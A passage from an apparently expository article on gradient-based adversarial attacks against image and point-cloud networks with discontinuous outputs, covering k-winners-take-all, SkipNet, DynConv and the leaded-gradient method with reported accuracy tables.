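From $x=0.4$, where $F=0.6$, a step of 0.2 to the right should lower $F$ to 0.4, but it raises $F$ to 2.4. A shorter step is less likely to cross the jump, but if it does, the error is just as large. From $x=0.4999$, a step of only 0.0002 raises $F$ by almost 2. At a kink, by contrast, the error shrinks to zero as the step does.

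The next gradient does not correct the mistake either. In the earlier two-ReLU example, the slope reversed beyond the kink and sent the attack back. Here the slope is still −1, so the attack continues to the right and would have to reach $x=2.4$ to regain the value it started with. Tao and colleagues likewise note that in adaptive networks, it may be difficult for an attack to turn back after crossing a jump.

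Short steps still have some use. An attack that starts at 0.4 and takes steps of 0.01 lowers $F$ to 0.5 before it crosses the jump, and if it keeps its best image, it will return that one. But if it starts at 0.6, where $F=2.4$, it moves right and never takes the step of 0.2 to the left that would lower $F$ to 0.6.

Testing moves of several lengths can reveal jumps if some of the moves are very short. In a continuous network, the difference between the actual change and the change the gradient predicts shrinks toward zero as the moves get shorter. Where jumps are dense, the difference stays large for some images even at the shortest distances and in 64-bit arithmetic.

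### k-winners-take-all and how it failed

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately built a network with dense jumps. They replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in an entire layer and sets the rest to zero. In their main experiments, $k$ was 10% or 20% of the layer.

Suppose a layer has two units with values 1.00 and 0.99, and $k=1$. The layer's output is (1.00, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the second value to 1.01, the output becomes (0, 1.01). The input to a unit in the next layer with weights of 3 and −2 would then jump from 3 to −2.02. Max-pooling causes no such jump, because it outputs only the larger number, and the next layer applies the same weight to it whichever unit it came from.

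Xiao and colleagues proved that as a layer with random weights gets wider, smaller changes to the image are enough to change the winners. The winners change much less often when the weights change and the image stays fixed, which is why training still works. Their strongest attack left an ordinarily trained 18-layer ResNet with 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for the same design with ReLU. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

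Tramèr and colleagues examined the loss around clean images and found plateaus. The loss stayed roughly constant until a tiny change to the image shifted it abruptly to another plateau. They increased PGD from at most 40 steps to 400, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance.

They then estimated the slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 for each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had made adversarial training worse. The attack needs two million perturbed images for every image attacked, but it shows that the defence had not removed the adversarial examples.

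The printed formula averages the gradients at the perturbed images, while the method proposed in the text estimates the slope from differences in the loss. The two are not equivalent when the function jumps. In the one-line example, every gradient is −1, so their average is also −1, but an estimate based on function values includes the jump. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average of $F$ around $x=0.6$ has a slope of about +3.8, which correctly sends the attack to the left.

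### Adaptive networks and the leaded gradient

Adaptive networks have jumps as a side effect of saving computation. Tao and colleagues attacked two kinds of adaptive image classifier, SkipNet and DynConv. SkipNet runs only some of its layers, selected separately for each image, and DynConv computes its convolutions only at selected positions. In both, a small subnetwork computes a score for each layer or position, which is used only if its score is positive.

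Let $u$ be the input to an optional layer $H$, and let the switch $o$ be 1 or 0. The output is

$$u'=o\,H(u)+(1-o)\,u .$$

Ordinary backpropagation treats $o$ as a constant, so the gradient contains no information about what would happen if the switch changed. Tao and colleagues call this a lagged gradient. Their leaded gradient replaces the switch with a sigmoid of the score $c$,

$$\hat o=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda c}},$$

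and the product rule then adds the term

$$\big(H(u)-u\big)\,\frac{\partial\hat o}{\partial x}.$$

This term multiplies the effect of running the layer by how quickly the softened switch responds to the image.

In the one-line example, replacing the bracket with a sigmoid of $20(x-0.5)$ changes the slope at $x=0.6$ from −1 to +3.2. A step of 0.2 now goes left and lowers $F$ from 2.4 to 0.6. At $x=0.4$ the softened slope is also +3.2, and the same step wrongly raises $F$ from 0.6 to 0.8, though this is a much smaller increase than jumping to 2.4.

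The right $\lambda$ depends on the step length. At $x=0.8$, the softened slope with $\lambda=20$ is −0.9, so the attack still moves away from the jump. With $\lambda=5$ the slope is +0.5, so the attack moves left, and a step of 0.4 would reach the lower side. A long step therefore needs a smaller $\lambda$, which makes the switch more gradual. Tao and colleagues found that small values of $\lambda$ worked best for large steps.

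The next table gives the accuracy that FGSM left on ImageNet, in percent. Without an attack it was about 77% for both networks.

| Budget (levels) | SkipNet, ordinary | SkipNet, leaded | DynConv, ordinary | DynConv, leaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.14 | 10.09 | 11.69 | 11.31 |
| 2 | 9.45 | 6.82 | 10.20 | 7.84 |
| 4 | 11.61 | 5.35 | 11.60 | 4.52 |
| 8 | 15.33 | 5.25 | 14.37 | 3.36 |
| 16 | 12.28 | 4.28 | 11.31 | 2.54 |

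The leaded gradient makes little difference for a step of 1 level but removes most of the remaining accuracy for a step of 8. This is strong evidence that it improves long single steps, but weaker evidence that jumps are the reason. At the same budget, FGSM with the ordinary gradient left the static ResNet-101 with 12.89% accuracy, only 2.4 points less than SkipNet, although the static network has no jumps. The leaded gradient lowers SkipNet's accuracy by a further 10 points, so much of its advantage may come from something other than the jumps.

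The softening itself is one possible explanation. Tao and colleagues also used the softened switches in the forward pass, and they tuned $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 40. At the lower end of that range, every switch is close to one half unless its score is enormous, and the derivative of the switch with respect to the score is at most 0.000025. The extra term then almost disappears, leaving the gradient of a blended network in which every optional layer is half on. Xie and colleagues similarly improved FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 by smoothing the slope of ReLU. Tao and colleagues did not include an attack with smoothed slopes on the static ResNets, which would have shown how much of the gain is unrelated to jumps.

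### Many small steps on adaptive networks

Tao and colleagues argue that the usual remedies for a misleading gradient can fail when the output jumps, because they depend on local slopes. Their results on CIFAR-10 give little support for this. When BIM could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, 100 steps with the ordinary gradient fooled both SkipNet and DynConv on every image. By the end of the attack on SkipNet, an average of 14.58% of its 53 optional layers, or about eight per image, had switched on or off, so the attack succeeded despite crossing jumps.

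When attacks could change only 5% of the pixels, the leaded gradient raised PGD's success rate from 51.20% to 52.21% on SkipNet and from 44.92% to 45.95% on DynConv. These were the largest gains among four iterative attacks, and the smallest gain was 0.08 points. On these image classifiers, many small steps work almost as well with the ordinary gradient as with the leaded one. A more direct test would have used smaller budgets and let the attacks change any pixel.

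### Point clouds, where position is a switch

The strongest evidence that the gradient can mislead iterative attacks comes from point clouds, which are sets of points in space recorded by a laser scanner or depth camera. A 3D sparse convolution network divides space into small cubes called voxels and computes only at those that contain a point. Moving a point across the face of a voxel can therefore switch part of the computation on or off.

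The attacks move each point by up to a fixed distance along each axis, in 30 or 50 steps. The networks label every point. A class's intersection over union is the number of its points that are labelled correctly, divided by the number of points that belong to the class or receive its label. Each cell in the table gives the mean over classes, in percent, first with the ordinary gradient and then with the leaded one.

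| Budget | ScanNet | S3DIS | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.22 | 65.47 | 66.91 |
| 0.005 m | 60.44 / 24.35 | 57.53 / 48.20 | 34.43 / 33.63 |
| 0.01 m | 55.51 / 10.87 | 52.35 / 39.65 | 29.77 / 29.13 |
| 0.02 m | 38.65 / 5.09 | 45.24 / 30.93 | 16.01 / 15.17 |
| 0.05 m | 8.70 / 2.78 | 21.21 / 7.45 | 9.17 / 8.50 |

The choice of $\lambda$ doesn't explain the difference on ScanNet. With a budget of 0.005 m, even the worst of the eight values that Tao and colleagues tried left a score of 46.14, compared with 60.44 for the ordinary gradient. The extra computation is modest at this budget, with 1.7 times as many operations, but it rises to about four times as many at 0.05 m.

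The three datasets differ in what the network receives. In the indoor scenes of ScanNet and S3DIS, a point's only features are its colours, so its position affects the network almost entirely through the voxel it occupies. In *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021) explain that they could get an ordinary gradient for the positions only by blending the coordinates into the voxel features. In the street scenes of SemanticKITTI, the coordinates are themselves input features. The ordinary gradient therefore carries real information about the effect of moving a point, and the leaded gradient gains less than one percentage point. In the 2021 experiments it gained up to 5.8 points on this dataset, still far less than on ScanNet.

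Whether an attack needs a leaded gradient therefore depends less on whether the network has jumps than on how much of the input's effect on the output passes through the switches. If an adaptive network also responds smoothly to its input, ordinary PGD with many small steps is a reasonable first attack. In a second run, the tester should soften the switches and try several values of $\lambda$, then restore the original switches before checking whether the altered inputs fool the network.
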